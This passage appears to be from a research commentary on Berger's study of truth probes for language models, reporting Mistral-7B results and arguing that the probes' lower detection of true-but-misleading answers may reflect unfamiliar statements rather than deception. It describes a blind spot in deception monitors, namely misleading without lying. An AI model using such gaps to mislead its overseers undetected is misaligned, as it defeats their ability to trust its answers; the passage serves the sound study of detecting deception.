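| Mistral-7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Berger concludes that truth probes have a blind spot for deception without lying. Probes trained on bare statements had a detection rate 23 to 36 percentage points lower for misleading answers than for lies. But none of the misleading answers is false, so a perfect truth probe would flag none of them, and by that standard these probes flagged far too many.

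Deception cannot explain the high rate for bare statements. Without the question, the sentence about African predators is an ordinary true statement and doesn't mislead anyone. Berger wrote the misleading answers by hand, and they are vaguer and more varied than most of the training statements. The probes may instead be unreliable on true statements that differ from those in the training data.

In the dialogue format, the probes flagged more of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. Berger suggests that they may have detected deceptiveness as well as falsehood. They might also have been reacting to unexpected replies, since a sentence about predators is an odd answer to a question about hippos. The Mistral probe's results call for caution, because it was only 61 per cent accurate on ordinary true and false statements and flagged misleading answers more often than lies.

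Berger recommends adding misleading truths to the training data. This would change what the label means, because Bronston's answer would be in the same class as a lie even though it is true. A dataset builder who wants to study both truth and deception would need to label them separately.
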